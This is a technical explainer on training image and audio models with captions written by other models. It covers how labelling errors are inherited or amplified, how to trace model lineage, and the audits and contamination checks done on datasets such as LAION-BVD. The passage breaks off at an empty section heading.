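# Training perception models on labels written by other models: how errors are inherited and how to check for them

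## What model-written labels are and why they are used

Models that interpret images and sound learn largely from pairs, such as a photograph with a caption or a recording with a transcript. The written half of each pair is the label. It can come from a person or from the web page where the photograph appeared, but increasingly another model writes it. This is now standard practice in image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) says the industry has settled on using large vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, to replace web captions with more detailed ones.

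A pipeline that uses model-written labels has up to four roles. The labeller takes an image or recording as input and writes the label. The rewriter, which many pipelines don't have, is a language model that turns existing text into training text without access to the image or recording. The student is trained on the labels. The judge scores or compares the outputs of other models.

### A photograph and a sound clip

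Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains an aerial photograph of a house with a swimming pool. The text that came with it is "10840 SW 126th St photo067", which doesn't help a model learn what a pool looks like. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, gave the photograph to several captioning models. One version of BLIP wrote "overview of a large backyard with a swimming pool and patio". Its successor BLIP2, which they later used for most of their experiments, wrote "3344 sw 7th st, palm beach". This address differs from the one on the web page, and the caption doesn't mention the pool. A statement about something that is not in the image or recording is called a hallucination.

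A rewriter could have improved the wording of either caption, but it could not have detected that the address was wrong. Rewriters mostly repair style. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a labeller trained on Facebook and Instagram videos wrote the captions, and about 3% of them contained repetition. A small Llama language model, instructed to be vivid and stay under thirty words, then rewrote the captions, which removed the repetition. A wrong object in the original caption would most likely have remained in the rewritten one.

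Nguyen and colleagues trained their students, which were image-text models, from scratch on the photographs and captions, without using a rewriter. In some runs, they used the entire pool with BLIP2's captions and no filtering. The judge was an existing model of the same design as the students, and it scored how well each caption matched its picture. They tested the students on 38 benchmark tasks with fixed answers.

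*LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) cut Creative Commons YouTube videos at their silences into clips of 5 to 120 seconds. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, acting as judge, ranked the candidate labellers, with two human listeners as a check. The builders then picked two, Qwen3-Omni and MOSS-Audio, and each labelled half of the clips that needed captions, writing a short caption of 12 words on average and a longer one of about 29. For clips with speech, specialist models first estimated the language, the emotion, and the speaker's age and gender, and the labeller received these estimates along with the audio. If a specialist model takes a teenager for an adult, the labeller's prompt contains that mistake. The student, a family of models named CLAP2, then trained on the clips and captions.

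One model, or one family, can hold several of these roles. BLIP2 was a student before it was a labeller, since its training data included captions written by BLIP. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, models from the same OpenAI family filtered the training pairs and scored the captions, and the student used that family's design. In *MiMo-Audio*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2025) trained a captioner to describe the voices, moods and backgrounds in its recordings, and then trained an audio-language model on a corpus that the captioner had helped annotate. A model's lineage is its ties to other models through shared weights, shared data or training on each other's outputs.

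### Kinds of label

Longer captions tend to contain more assertions, each of which the labeller can get right or wrong. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) built a captioner at Apple that can write captions of different lengths on request, from a single sentence of 10 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a dense description of more than 100. They used a language model to split the captions into separate assertions, and found an average of 2.5 in the shortest kind and 12.2 in the densest.

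A transcript is the words spoken in a recording. A coordinate label gives a position, such as a point on the screen or a box (the rectangle around an object, written as the pixel positions of its corners). A question-and-answer label pairs the input with a question ("What colour is the car?") and the answer the student should give. Some kinds of label are easier for a person to check than others. A recording has close to one correct transcript, but two good captions of the same photograph may share few words.

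For transcripts the usual measure is the word error rate. It compares the machine's transcript with a reference label, meaning one that people made or checked, and counts the words replaced, left out and added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the reference

If the speaker said "do not open the valve" and the transcript is "do open the valve", one of five words is missing, so the word error rate is 20%. The measure weights every word equally, so omitting "not" raises the rate by the same amount as omitting "the".

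### Two ways of training on a label

Contrastive training teaches a model to match inputs with texts. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives N × N values. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j. The loss for image i, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

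loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all N texts in the batch, and τ is a learned number that controls how strongly training separates close candidates. A second term does the same for each text against all the images. The loss falls when an image's vector moves towards the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if the pool photograph is paired with a Palm Beach address, training moves the photograph's vector towards the address's vector.

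*CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to sound. The original CLAP model was trained on 128,000 audio-text pairs, a tiny fraction of the number used for CLIP. Students of this type output vectors rather than text. People use the vectors to search a collection by description, or to classify an image by finding the class name whose vector is nearest to the image's. The latter is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on that set of classes.

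Models that answer in words learn by next-word training. The student receives the image or audio together with the label up to some point, and must predict the next token:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | input, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the label and p is the probability the student gave it. For example, the first stage of training MiMo-Audio used a mix of transcribed speech, audio captions, interleaved speech and text, and plain text, and the Xiaomi team computed the loss on the text tokens alone. Errors in the label directly affect what the student learns under this method. The loss penalises the student for expecting a spoken word that the transcript omits, and rewards it for writing "dog" when a caption mentions a dog that is not there.

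Builders choose a method mostly based on what the student is for, but training efficiency also matters. Radford and colleagues found contrastive training about four times as efficient as training to predict the caption's words, measured by zero-shot classification on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

A trained CLIP model can also serve as a judge. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed scoring a caption by the similarity that CLIP assigns to it and the image:

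CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the caption's vector and v the image's. The factor 2.5 is there because the similarities they observed ran only from about 0 to 0.4, and it stretches them over a more readable range. The attraction is that the score needs no human reference captions, which are expensive to collect and which often penalise a good caption for using different words. On several collections of human ratings CLIPScore agreed with people better than the older measures that do need references. Its eye for detail is less sure. Hessel and colleagues took 32,000 images, each with a correct caption and a copy in which one noun phrase was wrong ("bicycle" for "motorcycle"), and CLIPScore preferred the correct one 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So roughly one swap in eight got past it, and these were pairs in which the judge had the right answer to compare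 with.

### Why builders use them

Models can caption data much faster than people can. AudioCaps, a standard set of human-written captions for sound, covers about 51,000 clips. Wijngaard and colleagues used models to caption 471 million clips in 3,884 node-hours, on machines with four GPUs each. For images, Nguyen and colleagues measured BLIP2 at 75 captions a second on a single GPU and used 4,740 GPU-hours to caption 1.28 billion photographs. People writing one caption a minute would have needed about 21 million hours. On some tasks, quality need not suffer much. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to write its training data, cites findings that such models match and sometimes surpass crowd workers at annotating text. It also warns that the models' hallucinations and biases can carry over into the dataset.

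Images on the web come with free text, but much of it does not describe the image. In the random sample that Nguyen and colleagues printed, a photograph of a racing circuit is paired with the text "Autozone", and an image of a crowd of children in a gymnasium is paired with "image8.JPG". Builders used to filter out such pairs, but the usual filters discard between 60% and 90% of all pairs, including many with good images. Captioning the images again lets builders keep them. With a pool of 128 million pairs and no filtering, replacing the web text with BLIP2's captions raised the student's ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 28.1%, and its average score at retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the reverse) from 13.2% to 41.7%.

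These gains are large, but some of them shrink under a fairer comparison. Training on well-filtered web text alone reached 29.7% on ImageNet, and the best mixture of web text and BLIP2 captions reached 31.7%. At 1.28 billion pairs, the mixture's lead over filtered web text fell to 1.2 points, though its advantage at retrieval remained at every size. Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different captioner. A CLIP student trained only on their short model-written captions scored 49.1% on ImageNet, while one trained on web text scored 65.7%. A student trained on a mixture of the two scored 66.6% and was much better at retrieval than either. *Xray-Visual Models* also reports better retrieval but worse classification for video. The likely reason is that web text, though noisy, names more distinct things (car models, places, breeds), whereas a captioner tends to use a narrower vocabulary.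 The case for model-written labels is strong, and for CLIP-style students it is strongest when the builder keeps some of the original text.

Training on model-written labels is older than captioning models. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) started with a handwritten-digit classifier that had only 100 labelled examples and trained it on unlabelled images too, using the class it predicted as most likely for each image as the label. The error rate fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. The classifier updated these labels at every training step, and Lee increased their weight gradually because too much weight too early disrupted learning from the real labels. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) groups together methods like this, which use a model's outputs as labels for unlabelled samples and then train on them. In 2022, BLIP extended the practice from class names to sentences by training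 partly on captions from its own captioner. By 2023, OpenAI was training the image generator DALL-E 3 on 95% model-written captions. Current pipelines generate several captions per image. For JoyAI-Image, an image generator from 2026, a Qwen vision-language model wrote short, long, extra-long and structured captions.

### Random and systematic error

The two kinds of labelling error that matter most here, random and systematic, can look identical in a single example. A random error is unrelated to the content of the input. BLIP2 sampled each word from the 50 most likely candidates, and a captioner that works this way will occasionally call a blue car black, and about as often call a black car blue. A systematic error recurs whenever a certain feature is present. *i1* (2026), a recipe for training image generators, describes one that comes from the pipeline rather than from the captioner misreading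 the image. If the labeller sees the whole photograph but the student gets only the central square, the caption may name an object near the edge that the student cannot see. The invented address on the pool photograph could be either kind. If BLIP2 produces addresses whenever a picture looks like a property advertisement, the error is systematic, even though the particular house number may be random.

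Systematic errors are the greater worry because a student can learn them as if they were true, although not all of them cause measurable harm. *i1* compared training on captions of the full images with training on captions of the cropped ones and found no meaningful difference in later performance. *TextTeacher* (2026), which uses captions to improve a vision model, cautions that a captioner's gender, racial or cultural biases could pass through its captions into the student's visual features, where they "may be difficult to detect and audit".

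A builder needs to know which of the labeller's errors reach the student and whether the judge would detect them. Detection depends on what information the judge is given. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) ranks captioning models with a panel of language models that receive the caption and a record of facts about the utterance, but not the audio. If the record is wrong, a caption that repeats the mistake will look correct to the panel. When Wijngaard and colleagues tested whether the specialist models' estimates improved their captions, they gave the judge, Gemini, the audio and the captions but withheld the estimates so that it could not simply confirm them.

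## Tracing which models shaped a dataset

To find out whose errors a dataset may contain, a builder can start by listing every model that selected, captioned, rewrote, filtered or scored the data. Filters are easier to miss than captioners and rewriters, whose text is in the dataset. *Improving Text-To-Audio Models with Synthetic Captions* (2024) used Audio Flamingo, an audio-language model, to write 20 captions for each clip and a CLAP model to rank them by their similarity to the sound. It kept the top three and dropped any caption with a similarity below 0.35. Although CLAP wrote none of the captions, sounds it represents badly could lose most of theirs.

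For each model, the list should give the exact version, the input it received, and the starting weights, components and training data its developers used to build it. The next step is to mark the ties between the models.

### Kinds of tie

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, defined three ties between a model that generates training data and a model that judges the result:

- **Same model.** The generator and the judge are identical.
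- **Inheritance.** Developers made one model by fine-tuning the other, or by training a separate base model on the other's outputs. Either model can be the ancestor.
- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes of one line, such as GPT, with a common architecture and largely overlapping pre-training data.

A study of text models found that such ties can raise a judge's scores, but the definitions apply to any two models in a pipeline.

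Perception models can also share parts. A vision-language model usually consists of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network, called a connector, that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. If two companies build on the same encoder without retraining it, and it gives nearly the same vectors for two different images, both companies' models are likely to confuse those images, even if their language models are unrelated.

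### LAION-BVD

*LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 80 million web videos totaling 13.5 million hours. The researchers used scene-detection software to cut 2.4 million of the videos into clips, and chose separate captioners for the pictures, the sound and individual frames.

| Step | Model | Documented ties |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning 55 million video clips | Qwen3-VL-2B | Same family as the language model in Audio Flamingo 3 |
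| Captioning 10 million audio clips | Audio Flamingo 3 | Contains parts of Whisper and Qwen-2.5; learned from text by GPT-4.1 |
| Choosing the frame captioner | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | Vision encoder of one candidate; same design as the frame students |
| Captioning 300 million frames | DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | Its SigLIP vision encoder is also in another candidate |
| Learning from the video captions | ViCLIP | Starts from CLIP weights trained on DataComp-1B, a set of web images |
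| Learning from the audio captions | CLAP | Inherits from Audio Flamingo 3 through its captions |
| Learning from the frame captions | CLIP | Inherits from DeepSeek-VL2-tiny through its captions |

The audio captioner depends on the longest chain of earlier models. In *Audio Flamingo 3*, Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) started with the encoder of Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and trained it further on captions by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 wrote each caption by merging a transcript, a description of the background sounds and a list of musical attributes. Where any of these was missing, Whisper or the older Audio Flamingo 2 supplied it. Some of Audio Flamingo 2's own training captions were made from video datasets. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) lists prompts for producing short audio captions from MiraData and Video ReCap, and another for removing implausible sounds from captions.

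A model also wrote MiraData's captions by describing the videos. A language model turned those descriptions into audio captions, and Audio Flamingo 2 was trained on them. GPT-4.1 then wrote captions using descriptions from Audio Flamingo 2, the encoder of Audio Flamingo 3 was trained on those captions, and Audio Flamingo 3 captioned LAION-BVD. Someone auditing the audio captions should therefore look for sounds that the picture suggests but the recording does not contain, such as barking when a dog is in view.

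To choose a captioner for the frames, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared seven small models on 100,000 web images and took the one with the highest CLIPScore, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, which scored 0.62. Phi-3.5-vision came second with 0.59. The CLIP model that computed the scores is also Phi-3.5-vision's vision encoder. This overlap did not decide the choice, because any advantage from it would probably have gone to Phi-3.5-vision.

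To check DeepSeek's captions, Hochlehnert and colleagues recaptioned part of DataComp-1B and trained new CLIP models on the old and new text. These models have the judge's design but not its weights. CLIPScore selects for captions that a CLIP model can easily match to their images, and retrieval tests also measure matching. With 128 million samples, the new captions raised retrieval on COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, from 33% to 42%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 40% to 23%. The judge was not used in either test, so the retrieval gain does not come from the judge scoring models with its own design.

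As with Apple's captioner, a narrower vocabulary probably explains the loss on ImageNet. ImageNet's class names appear about 21 million times in the 300 million frame captions, compared with about 141 million times in the same number of DataComp's web captions. The two sets contain different images, so some of that gap may reflect what people film, but the recaptioning test used the same images on both sides and still showed the loss.

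### The audit

Hochlehnert and colleagues also had people check 134 video captions and 134 audio captions. In each set, 106 were accurate. Three video captions and eight audio captions had major errors, meaning they substantially misrepresented the clip. The rest had minor errors, such as a wrong colour. The most common mistake was a wrong action in the video captions (17 cases) and a wrong sound event in the audio captions (10 cases).

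The paper concludes that audio captioning is more prone to substantial errors than video captioning. This may be true, but the samples are too small to establish it. If k of n captions have a major error and p = k/n, the Wilson 95% interval for the true rate is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives intervals of 3.1% to 11.3% for audio and 0.8% to 6.4% for video, which overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts directly, also provides no strong evidence of one. If the true rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about one time in five.

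The intervals are also wide in absolute terms. If the audited clips are typical, the full dataset contains 0.3 to 1.1 million badly wrong audio captions and 0.4 to 3.5 million badly wrong video captions. Finding out which rare errors recur would take a much larger audit.

### Test clips in the captioner's training data

A labeling model can also have trained on data used to test its students. The audio students' main retrieval tests were AudioCaps and a similar collection, Clotho. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared both with the published list of training files for the captioner, Audio Flamingo 3. None of Clotho's test clips were on the list, but 356 of the 975 AudioCaps test clips were. Audio Flamingo 3 had trained on those clips with captions other than the reference captions AudioCaps uses for scoring, but its students might still have benefited indirectly.

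To check whether the overlap had inflated the scores of students trained on LAION-BVD, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested 2,118 saved checkpoints from 140 training runs on 607 AudioCaps clips that Audio Flamingo 3 had not trained on. They measured recall at 5, the share of searches in which the right answer is among the first five results. Searching a smaller collection is easier, and going from 963 clips to 607 adds about 8.3 points by itself, so they compared each result with the score on a random set of 607 test clips. Inflation should show up as a larger drop on the clean clips for the LAION-BVD students than for other students.

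| Training data | Finding the caption for a sound | Finding the sound for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| All runs that included LAION-BVD | −1.20 | −3.49 |
| All other runs | −2.56 | −3.09 |
| LAION-BVD alone, 10 million clips | −0.81 | −2.52 |
| LAION-BVD alone, 1.7 million clips | −0.39 | −4.50 |
| LAION-Audio alone | +0.97 | −1.48 |

The paper concludes that the overlap does not explain the students' retrieval results, because the pooled LAION-BVD runs lost less than the others. The pooled figures support this in only one of the two retrieval directions. They also include students trained directly on AudioCaps or on AudioSet, the larger collection AudioCaps comes from, and that training is a separate reason to expect them to do worse on the clean clips.

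The fairer comparison is with LAION-Audio, an older dataset that contains neither. Students trained on LAION-BVD alone lost 1.0 to 3.0 points more than those trained on LAION-Audio, in both directions. The published comparison has no error margins, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it accounts for roughly 0.6 points of the 10-million-clip set's five-test average. That set led LAION-Audio by 0.8 to 2.0 points, depending on the size of the student. Without those 0.6 points, two of the four student sizes tested would keep most of their lead and two would keep only about a third.

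Results on Clotho are separate evidence that the effect is small. Audio Flamingo 3 had access to Clotho's training captions, so if it passed on the style of benchmark captions, its students should have done well on Clotho, but they did worse than students trained on LAION-Audio.

For video, Hochlehnert and colleagues searched LAION-BVD for test videos. They found 49 of the 885 source videos used for the MSR-VTT test and 33 of the 522 used for MSVD. Removing them changed retrieval scores by at most 0.4 points. This check covers the dataset's own clips but not the training data of Qwen3-VL, which wrote the captions.

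### The LLaVA models

LLaVA is a series of open vision-language models linked to other models through both weights and training text. According to the project's announcement, LLaVA (2024), LLaVA-NeXT reuses the pre-trained connector of its predecessor, LLaVA-1.5. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also reuses LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, the questions and answers that teach a model to follow requests. The LLaVA team expanded this data with answers by GPT-4V, so GPT-4V is also an ancestor of LLaVA-NeXT.

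Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, used the largest LLaVA-NeXT model, with 34 billion parameters, to write new captions for three image collections, and trained LLaVA-OneVision on the resulting 3.5 million samples. They described this as a simple attempt at self-improvement, in which an early version of the model generated the training data. The two models differed considerably, though, because LLaVA-OneVision used a Qwen-2 language model and the captioner used one based on Yi.

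Parameter counts can show whether a claimed tie between models is possible. The connector in the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT has 58.7 million parameters, compared with 31.5 million in the 13-billion version and 21 million in the 7-billion version, so it cannot have the same weights as either. Any influence of LLaVA-1.5 on LLaVA-OneVision through this captioner must have come through training data rather than a copied connector.

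A shared name is weaker evidence than a documented link. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) documents its link to LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, reporting that training started from that model's weights and reused its 85 million image-text pairs. Training also used about 8 million newly captioned video clips. The data and training sections give the clips' lengths in detail but do not name the captioner.

### When the lineage is undisclosed

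A gap like this should be listed as "unknown", not "no tie". Some of it can usually be filled in, because model cards often name the language model and the vision encoder even when the training data is secret. It is also reasonable to assume a family tie between two models from the same company.

Models from different companies may not be independent. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 tend to favour each other's captions. They could not determine whether this came from shared training data or similar designs, because developers of proprietary models don't publish those details.

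Builders can also reduce how much of a dataset's history they need to trace. *Preference Leakage* started its student models from pre-trained versions that had not been through instruction tuning. Instruction data often includes text written by other models, so skipping that stage removed a likely source of hidden links to them. For the final evaluation, tests with human reference labels are safer than a judge model whose training history is unknown. If the captioner's training data is secret, builders can use new recordings instead of a public test set that its training data may include.

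### Identifying the captioner from its text

A caption's wording can also help identify the model that wrote it. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL describe 10,000 images from four standard collections. Each model described each image under three prompts, ranging from "Describe the image" to a request for everything visible. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to identify the captioner, and tested it on captions of images not used in training. It was right 99.53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People choosing among three models, given 50 worked examples, were right 78% of the time.

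Rewriting captions with another model does not hide the original captioner very well. Some of the signal is in stock phrases. GPT-4o often wrote "image depicts", and Gemini often mentioned a "slightly low angle". But most of the signal survived rewording. With three candidate captioners, the classifier was still 95.6% to 97.9% accurate after a Qwen model had paraphrased the captions, and 92.9% accurate when it received only keywords. The captioners differ in what they mention, with Gemini using an average of 5.2 basic colour words per caption and GPT-4o using 2.1.

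To apply this to an undocumented dataset, a builder could caption a sample of its images with each suspected model, train a classifier on those captions, and run it on the dataset's own captions. But the classifier would attribute every caption to one of the suspected models, even if a different model wrote it. Tao and colleagues did not have this problem because they knew all the candidates in advance. Their captions could also run to hundreds of words, while most in LAION-BVD have fewer than twenty, so the classifier would have less text to use.

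Tao and colleagues also gave the captions to image generators and trained a second classifier to identify the captioning model from the generated image. With three captioning models, the best accuracy was 49.85%, compared with 42% for people and 33.3% for guessing. A simple classifier could still identify the captioning model from the generators' text encodings with at least 94% accuracy, so most of the information was lost later, during image generation. Captions that specified different shades or camera angles often produced similar images.

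This result is some reassurance for anyone who mixes captions from several models as prompts, but it is little evidence about training, because the generators had finished training before the experiment began. A generator trained from the start on captions that rarely mention colour might learn a weaker link between colour words and pixels, and this experiment could not have detected that.

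## Why some label errors cancel out and others are learned

Training compares a student's answers with the labels, so the true content of an image or recording affects the student only through those labels. Suppose that for an input x the labeller writes the label y with probability q(y | x), and the student gives that label the probability p(y | x). Averaged over many labels, the next-word loss is

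average loss = −Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

This is smallest when p equals q. If a labeller labels seven in ten photographs of foxes in snow "dog", the ideal student gives "dog" a probability of 70% for such photographs. It learns the distribution of the labels, and the formula does not include the true class.

For numeric labels such as coordinates, builders often use squared error. If the student predicts f, then

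average of (f − y)² = (f − mean of y)² + variance of y

The student learns the mean label for each kind of input. Each label can be written as y = t + b(x) + ε, where t is the true value, b(x) is the labeller's bias on inputs like x, and ε is noise that averages zero. The mean is t + b(x), so the noise cancels and the bias stays. For example, if the left edge of a box belongs at pixel 100 and the labels scatter evenly between 95 and 105, the student learns 100. If the labeller includes shadows in its boxes and so puts the edge at 92 on average, the student learns 92 for objects with shadows. More data of the same kind brings its prediction closer to 92.

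### A labeller that is wrong on one image in ten

Yes-or-no labels are different because the student usually has to give one answer. Suppose a labeller marks whether each of 1,000 kitchen photographs shows a microwave, and gets 100 wrong.

If the errors fall at random, about 90% of the labels are right for every kind of kitchen. An ideal student gives the right answer a probability of 90%. If it always outputs the more likely answer, it makes no mistakes, so it is more accurate than its labeller.

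Now suppose all 100 errors fall among the 120 photographs that show a refrigerator but no microwave. In that group, 83% of the labels are wrong. The same student predicts a microwave in all 120, so its error rate is 12%, worse than the labeller's 10%.

| Where the labeller's errors fall | Wrong labels | Student outputs the likelier answer | Student samples its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 0% | 10% |
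| Among kitchens with a refrigerator but no microwave | 10% | 12% | 10% |

The rise from 83% to 100% within the group is called amplification, because the student makes the error more often than its labels did. It happens for the same reason the random errors disappeared. When the student always chooses the more likely answer, any share of wrong labels below half becomes zero, and any share above half becomes 100%. Sampling answers in proportion to the learned probabilities would leave the share unchanged.

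Many models generate text at a setting between these two. A sampling temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before the model draws its answer. At a temperature of 0.7, odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer become about 10 to 1, so 91% of the answers in the refrigerator group are wrong. At the same temperature, a random error rate of 10% falls to about 4%.

Testing the students on more of the labeller's labels would give the worse student the higher score. The student that makes no mistakes would match only 90% of the labels, because the other 10% are wrong, while the student that wrongly reports 120 microwaves would match 98%.

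### What the example assumes

Random errors cancel out in this example only if there are many photographs of each kind. With a 10% random error rate and only three similar photographs, most of the labels are wrong 2.8% of the time. With a single photograph, the label is wrong 10% of the time. Random errors therefore do the most harm to what a student model learns about rare things.

To inherit a systematic error, the student must also be able to distinguish the affected group, so a more capable student can inherit an error that a weaker one would average out. If refrigerators are too small to make out at the resolution the student receives, it treats the 120 photographs like all other kitchens without a microwave. As long as there are more than 200 of these kitchens in total, most have the right label and the student doesn't learn the error.

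A student with too much capacity can memorise every label, including the random mistakes, if it sees a small dataset many times. When a new photograph resembles a memorised one, the student may repeat that photograph's label. Its answers then behave like samples from the labels, so it makes about as many errors as the labeller.

Finally, the photograph must contain enough information to determine the correct label. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of the women are nurses and every label is correct, a student that outputs the more likely answer will still call all of them nurses, amplifying a pattern in the data.

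Random errors are even less of a threat when there are more than two possible labels. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the c − 1 wrong classes. The right class remains the most common label as long as 1 − ε > ε/(c − 1), or equivalently ε < (c − 1)/c. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen et al., 2022) calls this limit the tipping point. It is 90% for ten classes, but drops to 50% if the errors in each class all go to one particular wrong class.

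Oyen and colleagues found no such safe zone when they tied the errors to features of the input. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes. The most harmful pattern put the errors on the most clear-cut examples, and it lowered accuracy significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. The effect was smaller in their tests on small photographs, which used four training methods designed to withstand bad labels. In these tests, an image's chance of a wrong label depended on its resemblance to other classes. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy was at most about 2.5 points lower than with errors that depended only on the class. At 40%, with each class's errors going to two wrong classes, it was about two to ten points lower, depending on the training method and the set of photographs. The harm from systematic errors therefore depends heavily on which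 images they affect.

### A second round, and how many human labels would repair it

Suppose the builder now uses the student to label 1,000 new kitchens. Every label in the refrigerator group is wrong, so the new labels can't correct the next student. They also lack the 17% that were correct in the earlier set, which might have alerted someone comparing similar photographs.

Correct human labels can restore the majority. If people relabel a random share h of the affected group in the first round, and one sixth of the remaining labels are right, the share of right labels is

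h + (1 − h)/6

This exceeds one half when h is more than 40%, or at least 49 of the 120 photographs. In the second round none of the remaining labels are right, so h must exceed 50%, or at least 61 photographs.

Relabelling 10% of the whole dataset does not achieve this. If 100 human labels are spread evenly over the 1,000 photographs, about 12 fall in the affected group of 120. Those 12 reduce the share of wrong labels in the group from 83% to 75% in the first round, or from 100% to 90% in the second, and the next student still gets all 120 wrong. The same 100 labels would be more than enough in either round if the builder knew which photographs were affected and relabelled only those.

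A second labeller can also help. If two labellers each label a random half of the photographs, as in LAION-Audio-XL, the right answer becomes the majority label again when the second labeller is wrong on less than one sixth of the affected group. The second labeller is unlikely to be that accurate if both learned the same error from a common ancestor model.

### Experiments with repeated labelling

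Taori and Hashimoto simulated a dataset that grows in rounds, each adding m human labels and k labels from the latest model. They then retrained the model on everything collected so far. Their theory limits how far a bias can grow. Let δ be the most that one training run adds to the bias in its data. If the bias in the dataset settles at D, the model's labels have a bias of at most D + δ, and they make up k/(m + k) of the new data. Setting D = (D + δ) × k/(m + k) gives D = δk/m, so the limit on the model's own bias is

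D + δ = δ × (m + k)/m

With four model labels for every human label, the limit on the bias is five times δ. A steady supply of human labels therefore bounds the bias, but the bound is useful only if δ is small.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities and the people performing them. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model exaggerated the imbalance, predicting female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models wrote four fifths of the new labels, and to 95% when they wrote half. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions shifted towards male. In a simpler test, half of the images showed dogs, and the classifier behaved much like a sampler, predicting labels in roughly the proportions found in its training data. The share of dog predictions rose by less than one percentage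 point over 90 rounds, while overall accuracy improved.

They also compared two ways of generating text. GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences, and they added part of its output to the training data for the next round. With sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Making the model memorise its training data lowered the final figure for beam search to 0.8, as the theory predicts for a model that behaves like a sampler. However, it also made the model much worse at predicting new text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose from 32 to 599.

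Model collapse is the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, looked for it in captioning and image generation. They had BLIP-2 caption a fixed set of photographs from COCO, trained it on those captions, and repeated this for ten generations, using 1,000 samples. They did the same with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which generated images from a fixed set of human captions. Some runs added a frozen model, whose weights did not change.

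BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with human captions, from 0 to 1. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. After ten generations Hu and colleagues found:

| Training data | Captioner, BLEU-4 | Image generator, FID |
|---|---|---|
| Its own latest output | 0.017 | 253.2 |
| Output of the original model throughout | 0.039 | 242.1 |
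| Its own output mixed with a different frozen model's | 0.071 | 194.2 |
| Its own output, re-paired by a frozen model of the other kind | 0.032 | 223.1 |
| Both models retrained on each other's output | 0.009 | 312.5 |

In the fourth row, a frozen captioner wrote new captions for the generated images, or a frozen image generator drew new images for the generated captions. Using a frozen model seems to help in both cases, although the captioner's gain from re-paired data is within the margin of error. Letting both models change made the results worse.

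BLIP-2's vocabulary grew and its grammar deteriorated, whereas text models' output often becomes repetitive in such loops. The match between caption and image, measured by CLIP, improved until the third generation and then declined. The images lost background detail and became more saturated. They also showed women more often, although the captions contained no gendered words, so the loop had produced a systematic error that was not in its starting captions. When Hu and colleagues reduced the saturation after each generation, most of the ten occupations they tested moved back towards the original gender ratio.

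*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) summarises the study as showing that a loss of rare content on either side spreads and grows. That summary fits the results for images better than those for captions. It is also hard to tell from the BLEU-4 scores how accurate the captions are, because BLIP-2's original captions were longer than COCO's, which lowers the score even for an accurate caption, and none of the measures counts false statements.

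### Replacing data or adding to it

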